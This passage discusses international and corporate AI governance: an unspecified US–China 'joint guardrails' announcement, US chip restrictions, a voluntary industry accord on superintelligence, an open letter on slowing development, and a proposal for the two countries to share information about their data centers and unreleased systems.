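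After meeting Xi, Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These restrictions may help the United States stay ahead, but they also give China less reason to trust an agreement that would preserve the American lead.

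American companies have not agreed on a common limit either. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the companies would still have the same reasons to race.

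By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed the July open letter on pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories asked for the tools to slow development but did not propose a common number.

Before governments can choose such a number, they need to know more about each other's AI programs. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major data centers are and how capable their unreleased systems are. Sharing this information would help them judge when to slow down and prepare for inspections. Neither country would have to give up any compute, but the one that is behind could learn how far behind it is.
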